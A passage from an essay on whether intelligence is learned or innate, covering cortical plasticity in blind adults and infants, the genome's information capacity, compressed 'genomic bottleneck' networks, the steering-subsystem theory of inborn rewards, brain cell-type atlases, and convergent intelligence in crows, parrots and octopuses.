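That suggestion is very close to Mountcastle's proposal. If the auditory cortex could handle vision because it was already running much the same procedure as the visual cortex, then neither region had to change what it computes, and Makin and Krakauer are right that nothing was reorganised. But the two regions would also have started out alike. Their paper is therefore a strong argument against the idea that cortex invents new computations after an injury, but a much weaker one against the idea that cortex runs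 the same computation in many places.

### Newer evidence from infants

Xiao and colleagues call the three conditions a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger versions of existing inputs could explain why parts of a blind person's visual cortex respond to difficult arithmetic or complicated grammar. Makin and Krakauer had anticipated this objection and argued that such complex tasks leave too many other explanations open. Xiao and colleagues keep the word "reorganization" but use it only to describe when a region becomes active and which other regions it works with. They don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

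Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have since studied the visual cortex before experience has had much effect on it. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, they compared scans of 475 infants about two weeks old with scans of 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together at rest. The table shows which other regions had the strongest functional connectivity with the visual areas.

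| Group | Secondary visual areas | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted adults | Hearing, touch and movement areas | Hearing, touch and movement areas |
| Blind adults | Prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
| Infants | Prefrontal cortex | Both about equally |

In their secondary visual areas, infants resembled blind adults more than sighted ones. Their overall pattern of connectivity correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. Some infants had been born early and had up to 20 weeks of visual experience, but this made no detectable difference, so sight must take longer than that to produce the pattern seen in sighted adults.

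This result partly supports each side. As Makin and Krakauer would expect, the coupling with the prefrontal cortex exists at birth, so blindness does not have to create it. But the pattern typical of sighted people is not there at birth, which counts against the idea that genes fix it and experience only fine-tunes it. Tian and colleagues also found changes that seem to result from blindness itself. In blind adults, for instance, the visual areas that respond to language are most closely coupled with the prefrontal areas that do so too. The infants showed no such match, though it is difficult to line up a newborn's brain with a map made from adults.

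Activity in two regions can rise and fall together without a direct connection between them. Several of the same researchers also worked on this study, the 2026 review and the paper arguing that cortex is pluripotent. Still, the results suggest a simple explanation for why a blind person's visual cortex responds to grammar. It receives signals from the prefrontal cortex from the start, no signals from the eyes compete with them, and it learns from the patterns it receives. It is still unclear how much the visual cortex contributes to understanding a sentence.

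### Specialised in adults or specialised by the genes

The main argument against a general-purpose cortex is that adult brains contain many specialized areas. One patch on the underside of the temporal lobe responds mostly to faces, another nearby to places, and a third to bodies. Evolutionary psychologists have often taken such findings as evidence for inborn modules, each shaped by natural selection for its own task.

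Reading shows why this doesn't follow. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so evolution has had no time to build a reading module. Yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex, the visual word form area, that responds especially to written words and lies in much the same place in each person. In a study that Makin and Krakauer cite, sighted people learned Braille, and this area responded to words they read by touch too. So a region can be specialised, and even have a predictable location, because of what a person has learned. The location presumably depends on existing connections that make one spot more suitable than others.

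Faces are a harder case, since primates have been looking at one another for tens of millions of years. Kosakowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that the regions that respond most to faces, places or bodies already do so in infants two to nine months old. Xiao and colleagues describe studies in which the face area of people born blind responded when they felt models of faces. According to *Using magnetic resonance imaging to assess visual deficits*, the general layout of the visual cortex, including the face and place areas, is present even in people whose eyes never formed, so waves of retinal activity can't have produced it in them.

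But experience also matters a great deal. In 2017 Arcaro and colleagues reported on macaques raised without seeing faces, because their caretakers wore welding masks. The monkeys had a normal map of the visual field and patches that responded to other categories, such as hands, but they had no face patches. They also didn't look at faces more than at other things. In an earlier experiment by Sugita, published in 2008, however, monkeys kept from seeing faces for six months or more still preferred pictures of faces.

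These results are compatible if the genes provide a rough map and a set of connections, and experience determines what each part of the map becomes good at. Monkeys and babies usually look straight at faces, so faces fall on the centre of the retina, and the face patches develop in the part of the map that handles central vision. Connections to regions involved in social life may explain why a blind person's face area responds to faces explored by touch. Neither result requires the genes to contain a description of a face. Sugita's monkeys suggest some inborn attraction to faces, but this could come from older circuits below the cortex, which would only have to make an infant look towards faces.

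The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes the best-known case for inborn knowledge. She proposes that babies start with a few systems of core knowledge for objects, other agents, approximate number and the geometry of places. In one experiment by her group, babies only a few days old heard sequences of syllables and then looked longer at displays with a matching number of shapes. They did this when the numbers differed by a factor of three, such as 4 and 12. The babies seem unlikely to have learned to match numbers across hearing and sight in so short a time. Many of the other experiments tested older babies, who had already spent several months watching the world.

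Core knowledge therefore seems to be real, at least for number, but it gives a learner only a start. A newborn that can tell 4 from 12 still has to learn arithmetic. Core knowledge is a prior that reduces how much experience a child needs. It doesn't require a cortex with separate parts for each topic, since connections laid down before birth could bias a general learner in the same way.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has shown that adults process language in a distinct network of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left. It responds to sentences whether people hear or read them, but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. Some people whose language network has been badly damaged by a stroke can still do sums and solve logical problems, so language is separate from much other thinking in adults. But the person born without a left temporal lobe shows that language doesn't depend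 on one particular piece of cortex, and the grammar responses in blind people suggest that cortex far from the usual network can at least contribute. As with faces, genes may influence where language usually develops more than how it works.

### How uniform is the cortex?

The regions of the cortex are not identical. The primary visual cortex (V1) has more densely packed neurons than other areas, and its layer for receiving input is unusually thick, while the same layer is thin in the motor cortex. In monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex have many times more spines than those in V1. Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared two distant regions of mouse cortex and found that the regions shared most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, but few of their types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals to other regions.

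Cortical areas also develop differently. Before birth, incoming fibres stay for months in a temporary layer below the cortex, then move up into it. According to Judaš and colleagues, this layer lasts longest under the prefrontal and other association areas, until about six months after birth. Visual areas differ in how much their development depends on sight. *The Development of Visual Areas Depends Differently on Visual Experience* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2013) found that the early visual areas of people born blind were thicker than normal, while the higher ones were not.

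Of these differences, a region's connections have the clearest effect on what it learns, since changing them made the ferrets' auditory cortex process visual input. Timing probably matters too, because a region that stays adjustable for longer can be shaped by later experience. Nobody knows whether the differences in spines and cell types amount to different settings of one procedure or to different procedures. Settings would be much easier for an engineer to reproduce, since they take only a few numbers for each region.

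The most useful experiment would be to send visual input to the prefrontal cortex. The auditory and visual areas are among the most similar parts of the cortex, and Makin and Krakauer consider it an open question whether a region without their shared features could have learned to see. The best sign that the similarity extends further is that the visual cortex of blind people responds to grammar. This shows that sensory tissue can take part in higher thought, but it doesn't quite show that the prefrontal cortex uses the same procedure as the sensory areas.

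So the evidence suggests that the cortex is fairly general within the senses, and perhaps beyond them, and that genes supply its connections, its timing and a rough map. A cortex like this probably needs less design information, but the evidence doesn't show what the shared learning procedure is or how hard it was for evolution to find. Ferrets have a flexible cortex too, so flexibility can't be what sets people apart. If mammals share a general learning procedure, humans must differ in how much cortex we have, how it is connected, and what other people teach us.

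## How much of a brain the genome can specify

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Each pair has four possible values and so carries two bits, so the genome can hold at most about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Recording one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

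Even this is too generous, because one bit doesn't identify the neurons that a synapse joins. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) uses a round figure of 10^11 neurons, so naming a synapse's target takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. If only 25 to 100 megabytes of the genome are useful, as the estimates quoted earlier suggest, the list would be 5 to 18 million times too long.

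A genome can have room to list every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a table of every possible connection between those neurons has only 302², or about 91,000, entries. At one bit per entry, the worm's genome could store the table 2,000 times over. The lowest estimate of the useful information in the human genome is also 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 circuits as complicated as the worm's nervous system. So although the human genome can't list the connections of the cortex, it could specify many small inborn circuits exactly.

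### Inborn behaviour from short rules

If the genome can supply rules for making connections, it doesn't have to list them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Other rules guide a growing nerve fibre to cells that carry a particular molecule on their surface, or repeat one small circuit many times. The number of synapses in a brain is therefore a poor guide to how much information is needed to build that brain.

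Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that rules of this kind account for most of what animals do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and young spiders hunt and build webs without being taught. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador's best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and layout, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

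Natural selection should favour such head starts. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive the month, and they will breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

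This argument is stronger for animals in general than for people. Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Spiders also have no cortex, so their webs are evidence about what a genome can build into a small circuit, but not about whether the human genome fills the cortex with knowledge.

Zador makes a more modest claim about mammals, that genes provide a scaffold and experience fills it in. When rat pups first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, already form a map in which each cell responds to a particular place. The tendency to make such maps is inborn, but their content depends on where the rat goes. Zador also sees no sign that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He suspects that the step from a mouse to a person is smaller than the step from the AI of 2019 to a mouse.

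### A small network that builds a large one

Simple wiring rules produce regular structures such as grids, but a grid can't build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, wanted to know whether compact rules could also specify a network that does something useful before it has learned anything. They used two artificial networks. The p-network (for phenotype) performs a task, and a much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's weights. For recognising handwritten digits, the method works like this:

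1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on 10,000 images.
2. Each of its neurons has a label of ten ones and zeros, which stands for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and learns to output the strength of the connection between them.
3. The g-network has too few parameters to memorise every connection, so it has to find patterns in them. The researchers then use it to generate a complete new set of weights for the p-network.
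4. The p-network resumes training from these weights, the g-network learns from the result, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

At the end, the researchers generate the p-network again and test it without further training. They look for a genome G that minimises J = E₀(G) + γH(G), where E₀ is the error before learning, H is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets the penalty for complexity. In practice, they choose a size for the g-network and minimise the error.

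| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the g-network had captured how the weights were arranged, not only their typical sizes. The method also worked on video games. In *BeamRider*, a shooting game, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well on its first attempt as a trained one.

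Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would select features useful for other tasks too, but the results were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Starting with a network generated for photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights would have. On the photographs, the generated networks performed better at first but then learned no faster than usual.

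The most encouraging result came from a simulated cheetah that earns a reward for running forwards. Networks that started from random weights often tumbled or glided upside down instead of running. Networks that started from weights produced by a g-network ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. However, the compression was only about fivefold.

A human brain would have to be compressed at least several hundred thousand-fold. Larger networks may be easier to compress, because the labels grow slowly as neurons are added. Telling N neurons apart takes labels of log₂ N binary digits, so a network with a million times as many neurons needs labels only 20 digits longer. But label length sets only a minimum size for the g-network, and a brain that can do more things probably needs more rules.

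The experiment also greatly simplifies the search. The g-network learns directly from the p-network's trained weights, as if what an animal learned during its life could rewrite its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Compact recipes for competent networks evidently exist, but natural selection has to find them through mutations, which could take vastly longer than learning them from trained weights.

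### Byrnes and Marblestone on what the genome stores

A genome with little room for knowledge could still specify what the brain should try to learn. Machine learning does this with a loss function, which scores a network's errors, or a reward function, which scores its actions. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, said that such functions may be evolution's main contribution in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers tend to use mathematically simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many loss functions, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages, together acting as a curriculum.

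Marblestone draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now studies AI safety. As Marblestone describes it, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out with little knowledge. The steering subsystem includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, body temperature and other basic needs. This subsystem contains inborn reflexes and drives, and it supplies the rewards.

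The theory has to explain how inborn drives attach to things that evolution could not foresee. For example, Marblestone would be ashamed to learn that he had misdescribed an eminent AI researcher's theory on a podcast, but no gene can specify what a podcast is. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires.

Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer using fear of spiders as an example. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region with its own crude vision, can detect something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. Inborn wiring triggers a flinch, and neurons in, say, the hypothalamus signal that the event was bad. From this reflex alone, a person would learn to avoid only very similar situations.

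Meanwhile, cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learn to predict the flinch from the brain activity just before it, with each flinch serving as feedback on their prediction. Their input includes the cortex's model of the world, which by then contains the idea of a spider and the word for it. Once these cells have linked the idea to the flinch, the word alone can activate them. If somebody says there is a spider on your back, you feel alarmed even though you have seen nothing and the original reflex can't process speech.

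So the genome has to supply the reflex and a mechanism for predicting it, and the rest comes from ordinary learning. Shame could work the same way if the steering subsystem can roughly detect friendliness or status. Patel adds that a reward function may take only one line of computer code, so even a thousand would fit easily in a genome.

This comparison makes the genome's task look easier than it is. A line of code can be short because it calls other code, but the genome must also build the circuit that detects scuttling. When Patel raised a similar problem, Marblestone agreed that the steering subsystem needs its own senses, and said that wiring it probably takes up much of the genome's space. He also describes the theory as very speculative, though it is consistent with the previous section's finding that monkeys preferred faces without having seen any.

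### Counting types of neuron

Marblestone's main evidence is that some parts of the brain contain a much greater variety of neurons than others. In a circuit that works without learning, each neuron has to find the right partners, and Marblestone thinks it most likely does so by recognising molecules on their surfaces. Such a circuit therefore needs many molecularly distinct types of neuron. A circuit that learns can repeat a few types, because experience adjusts its synapses. If he is right, the hypothalamus and brainstem should have many more types of neuron than the cortex.

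Researchers can check this by measuring which genes are active in individual cells and grouping similar cells into clusters. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted about four million mouse cells into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them made up of neurons.

| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex and the rest of the pallium | 517 |
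| Inhibitory neurons of the pallium, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring region | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory neurons | 1,040 |

The last three groups contain 3,875 clusters, about three-quarters of the neuronal total. The cortex can have at most 1,568, and the true number is much lower because many of the inhibitory clusters belong to other regions, such as the striatum. Some clusters also appear in two groups. The imbalance is still large, especially since the pallium has at least four times the volume of any other major part of the mouse brain.

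The atlas Marblestone has in mind is *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023). It identifies 4,998 clusters of cells, with the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

The human brain shows the same imbalance. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports more than 3,300 cell types, grouped into 461 clusters, with many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. According to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, the researchers sampled over three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. One loose group of neurons, common in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, contains 1,145 of the finer types.

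Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas of the human cortex and found that they share many cell types, though some types occur only in particular areas. The clearest examples of these were excitatory neurons in the layer of the primary visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. This supports Marblestone's view that the genome largely reuses one plan across the cortex, with local adjustments.

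The number of clusters depends partly on how finely researchers divide their data, so the exact totals mean less than they seem to. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* covers 433,369 nuclei, which fall into 452 clusters according to the review *From identity to function*. The other atlas has nearly the same number of clusters, slightly more, for the whole brain.

The two mouse atlases also don't agree closely on individual clusters. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) could match only 2,009 pairs of clusters across the two atlases, and agreement was especially poor in the hypothalamus. But the atlases largely agreed on which regions had more clusters, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem have more variety is therefore more reliable than any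 particular count.

The differences between clusters also matter. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain closely resemble one another, while the pallium has fewer clusters that differ more. A single area of cortex contains more clusters than many of the small structures in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those regions have high totals partly because they consist of many small structures, each with its own neurons, as we would expect if they contain many separate inborn circuits.

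The claim that these circuits provide rewards for learning needs further evidence. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and swallowing, and would need many specialised neurons for these jobs even if Marblestone were wrong about loss functions. To test the claim, researchers would have to trace the connections of particular types of neuron and see whether their activity changes what the cortex learns.

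The number of types isn't a direct measure of design information either. Langlieb and colleagues could identify most clusters by a combination of about three genes, so the same genes help to define many types. Specifying whether each of 5,000 types connects to each of the others would take about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the genome's useful information. A table for the 517 excitatory types of the pallium would take only about 33 kilobytes. Real wiring rules also have to cover the distance, number and strength of connections, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the genome could specify the steering subsystem's wiring in some detail.

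Mice have the same imbalance as people, so it can't explain what is special about human intelligence. Marblestone thinks our ancestors gained a larger cortex and some changes to their social instincts, and that the two together needed very few genetic changes. Patel suggests that once children were inclined to learn from their elders, a larger cortex became more useful, which would help explain why brains grew so quickly. This fits the evidence on culture, but nobody knows how many mutations were involved. *From identity to function* reports that a third of the neuron clusters compared in three parts of the hypothalamus occurred in humans but not in mice. The steering subsystem has evidently changed since our last common ancestor with mice, but this comparison can't show how much of the change came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

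### Was evolution a kind of pretraining?

Developers usually begin by pretraining a language model on a huge body of text, which gives the weights most of their knowledge. Shorter training then adapts the model to particular uses. If evolution did something similar for the brain, this could explain why children learn so much from so little data. Zador suggests that the training of artificial networks might as well be called "supervised evolution". A network that starts from random weights has to find regularities that animals get partly from their own experience and partly from their ancestors'.

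The genome's size is a serious objection to taking the comparison literally. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is over 250 times the genome's total capacity and at least 2,000 times its useful content. Parents also can't pass on their synapses, which Zador contrasts with transfer learning, where developers reuse most or all of one network's weights for a related task.

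Evolution also gets much less information from each life than a network gets from its data. Pretraining corrects a language model on every word it predicts, whereas natural selection responds only to how many offspring an animal leaves. Zador notes that quadrillions of animals contributed to evolution, but nearly everything they experienced was lost when they died.

Still, a small genome doesn't rule out pretraining altogether. The g-networks built by Shuvaev and colleagues preserved much of a trained network's skill in a few thousand parameters. The human genome could likewise give the cortex a useful starting state, if general rules can generate that state. But the genome has no room for the many detailed facts that a language model acquires.

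Zador suspects that the small genome is an advantage, because it forces evolution to find rules that work widely. He points out that the genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. But much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive, and a larger set of working instructions would have more places where a mutation could do harm. Our genome may therefore be small for reasons unrelated to learning.

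Marblestone thinks evolution is more like writing the training code than running it. In his view, evolution set the brain's layout, learning procedure, and reward and loss functions, and each individual's learning adjusts most of the synapses. Such code can be very short, as Karpathy's 200-line program shows. If Marblestone is right, inherited knowledge can't be the main reason a child needs so much less text than a language model does.

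Engineers would not need to copy the whole steering subsystem, since a machine has no use for a fear of spiders or a craving for salt. An inborn interest in faces and voices could be harder to leave out, because it may lead babies to the people they learn from. Engineers could test this by giving otherwise identical networks different loss functions and measuring how much experience each needs.

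## Crows, octopuses and the repeated evolution of intelligence

Our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because nobody could ask the question on a planet where it had failed to evolve. Other clever animals, such as crows and octopuses, are better evidence because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, observers could exist on a planet without a second clever lineage.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives the example of sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1% or 90% of planets like ours, and we start out thinking the two figures equally likely. Our ancestors didn't need sonar, so finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 90 times as likely as the lower one. The same reasoning fails for human intelligence, but it works for crow intelligence if that evolved separately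 from ours. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

### What crows and parrots can do

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. The cleverest birds are probably parrots and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens, rooks and jays. Shulman and Bostrom mention a captive crow, Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive other birds to protect hidden food. According to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, corvids can also plan for future needs and recognise themselves in a mirror. The best-known case among parrots is Alex, a grey parrot that learned to name dozens of objects and count to six.

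In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), young ravens took an adapted version of the tests that Herrmann and colleagues had given to apes and toddlers, and did about as well as the apes on most of them. But macaques and baboons had also matched the apes on those tests, so the result puts ravens in the range of monkeys and apes without showing that they are as clever as chimpanzees.

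One experiment shows how easily people can overestimate these birds. In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015) gave 12 crows of a species famous for making tools a problem that took two birds to solve. A transparent box with food on a collapsible platform stood between two cages. A stone dropped through a hole in the top would release food into both cages, but only one bird could reach the hole and only the other had a stone. Each crow first learned to drop stones into the box by itself. Once paired, every crow began passing stones to its partner within 21 trials.

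To find out whether the crows understood why this worked, the team offered six of them a single stone and a choice of two boxes. One box held meat, which the crows preferred, but they needed a partner to open it. The other held dog food, and a crow could open it alone. A crow that understood the partner's role would choose the meat when it had a partner and the dog food when it didn't. None of the six did this. On average, they passed the stone in 6 of 20 trials with a partner and in 4.7 of 20 with an empty cage next door.

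In training, the crows had earned food by dropping stones into the hole. Jelbert and colleagues think they were still trying to do this, and put the stone as close to the hole as they could. That spot happened to be within the partner's reach. In another test, crows passed stones even when their partner got 25 times as much food as they did.

Chimpanzees, by contrast, wait for a partner and fetch the one who has helped most effectively before, and elephants will wait for up to 45 seconds. Jelbert and colleagues infer that some parts of intelligence evolve separately, so that an animal can understand tools without understanding cooperation. Six birds are a small sample, but rooks, grey parrots and capuchin monkeys have also failed to wait for a partner in similar tests. The monkeys' failure suggests that the limit has little to do with having a bird's brain. The team suspects that animals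 come to understand cooperation through a demanding social life, which New Caledonian crows lack because they live in small families. That can't be the whole explanation, since rooks also failed and can form groups of more than 200.

### As many neurons as a monkey

Some birds have a lot of neurons in brains that once seemed too small for much intelligence. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species using the isotropic fractionator, the method that gave the human total of 86 billion. Their main result, described in *Bird brains*, is that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, and a blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion. The macaw's count is slightly higher than the 1.7 billion in the cortex of a rhesus macaque, whose whole brain is over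 four times as heavy.

Bird neurons are small and tightly packed, and an unusually large share of them are in the pallium. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with about 1 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

These counts help separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain size. If ability depended on brain mass, a macaw should be much less capable than a cow. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* also reports a survey in which birds with more neurons in the pallium were more innovative. But neuron number may not explain everything, because a raven has only about a fifth as many neurons in its pallium as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. Either the tests on which they tied miss real differences, or a raven gets more out of each neuron.

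### Did the same circuit evolve twice?

The mammalian neocortex has six layers, whereas most of a bird's pallium consists of dense clusters of neurons. Yet their circuits are similar. In both groups, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus and pass them to integrating neurons, which pass them to output neurons that send signals out of the pallium. Birds have two such circuits, one in the hyperpallium, at the top of the brain, and one below it in the dorsal ventricular ridge.

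If the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit, crows are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than they seem, because the circuit might have needed extraordinary luck to evolve once, after which both groups inherited it. In February 2025, *Science* published three related studies relevant to this question, two of which had appeared as preprints in 2024.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.) They injected embryos at different ages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after the injection kept this label, so the researchers could later see where they had ended up and which part of the circuit they belonged to.

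| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium it comes from | Neurons that form earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal (upper) | Output |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No fixed order |
| Gecko ridge | Ventral (lower) | Input |
| Chick ridge | Ventral | Input |

In mammals, the ventral part mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell, so the circuit in a bird's ridge differs from ours in both its origin and its order of assembly. The hyperpallium comes from the same part of the embryo as our neocortex, but it is also assembled in a different order. The gecko results are less certain because they come from only two or three embryos at each stage.

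Gene activity also differed. When the team grouped chick and mouse neurons that had formed early, all four inhibitory groups were a mixture of the two species, but four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do similar work.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured gene activity in many more cells, about 92,000 from adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron had a clear counterpart in the mouse, and so did several excitatory types in the hippocampus. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had changed a great deal.

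*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) instead compares cell types by the switches that control their genes. The team trained neural networks to recognise a cell's type from the DNA of its active switches. Networks trained only on mouse or human cells could sort chicken cells into the right broad classes. Excitatory neurons again differed most between species, but their similarities followed a pattern. Neurons in the upper layers of the mammalian cortex were most like those in the chicken's hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, which makes up most of the ridge. Neurons in the deep layers were most like those in the mesopallium, which lies between the hyperpallium and the nidopallium.

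These resemblances don't prove a shared origin, because neurons from different lineages can become alike, as Zaremba and colleagues found in chickens. In the embryo, neurons of the hyperpallium and the nidopallium belong to separate lineages and have mostly different patterns of gene activity, but by adulthood several types are practically indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that they become alike soon after hatching, when both regions start to receive much more sensory input. Doing similar work could also explain why a bird's neurons resemble a mammal's.

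The case for separate evolution is good but not conclusive. It assumes that an inherited circuit would keep its place and order of development, as the circuits of the cerebellum have. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that evolution could have kept the circuit while changing how embryos build it, and that their methods can't rule this out. They consider it unlikely, partly because nobody has confirmed a similar circuit in fish or amphibians.

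On the present evidence, the common ancestor passed on a pallium, the stem cells that build it, most types of inhibitory neuron and the basic parts of the hippocampus. Many of the excitatory neurons and the circuit that connects them probably evolved more than once. The ancestor may also have passed on the rules by which synapses change during learning, but none of the three studies examined those rules.

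All three studies used chickens, which are not considered especially intelligent, and geckos have similar circuits. The circuit therefore can't explain why crows are clever. Parrots and corvids, like monkeys and apes, have a very large number of neurons in the pallium, while chickens and geckos do not. This fits the idea that primates became more intelligent largely by enlarging a brain of ordinary design.

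### Octopuses

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Their last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Its other descendants include earthworms. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They learn and remember, communicate by sight and use tools, and some carry coconut shell halves around to hide in.

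A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms, which can control many of their own movements. Its brain is a ring of tissue around the gullet. Octopuses behave flexibly without a pallium, so whatever birds and mammals inherited in theirs can't be essential for such behaviour.

But octopuses have fewer neurons in their whole bodies than a raven has in its pallium, and they have little opportunity for culture. Most species are solitary and live only a year or two, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so the young can't learn from her. As Shulman and Bostrom note, a short life also leaves less time to benefit from better learning. Octopuses are therefore a more independent case of evolved intelligence than crows, but probably a less impressive one, though few tests compare the two directly.

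### What convergence leaves open

Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of these animals. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system to the human level. It may be easy to evolve to the level of crows and octopuses, but require an extremely unlikely step to reach the human level. Or their wormlike ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve, which would have given all its descendants a head start.

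The history of eyes makes it more plausible that intelligence evolved repeatedly because of a lucky common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share control genes such as *PAX6* that the common ancestor already had. Intelligence could depend on some equally old but less obvious feature. To explain octopus intelligence as well as ours, that feature, perhaps the neuron itself, would have to be at least 560 million years old. This would matter to engineers only if real neurons do something important that artificial ones don't. Shulman and Bostrom think this is possible, because even models that predict a neuron's behaviour well may leave out something that matters.

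They also doubt whether the brains of crows or octopuses could be scaled up to the human level. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by making it bigger, and a crow's skill with tools might be similarly narrow. The stone-passing experiment partly supports this worry. But birds with more neurons in the pallium seem to be more inventive, at least up to the two billion or so of a large parrot. If packed as densely as a macaw's, the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would fit in a brain of about 170 grams. Nobody knows whether a bird with such a brain would think like a person, but the need to stay light enough to fly could explain why none has evolved.

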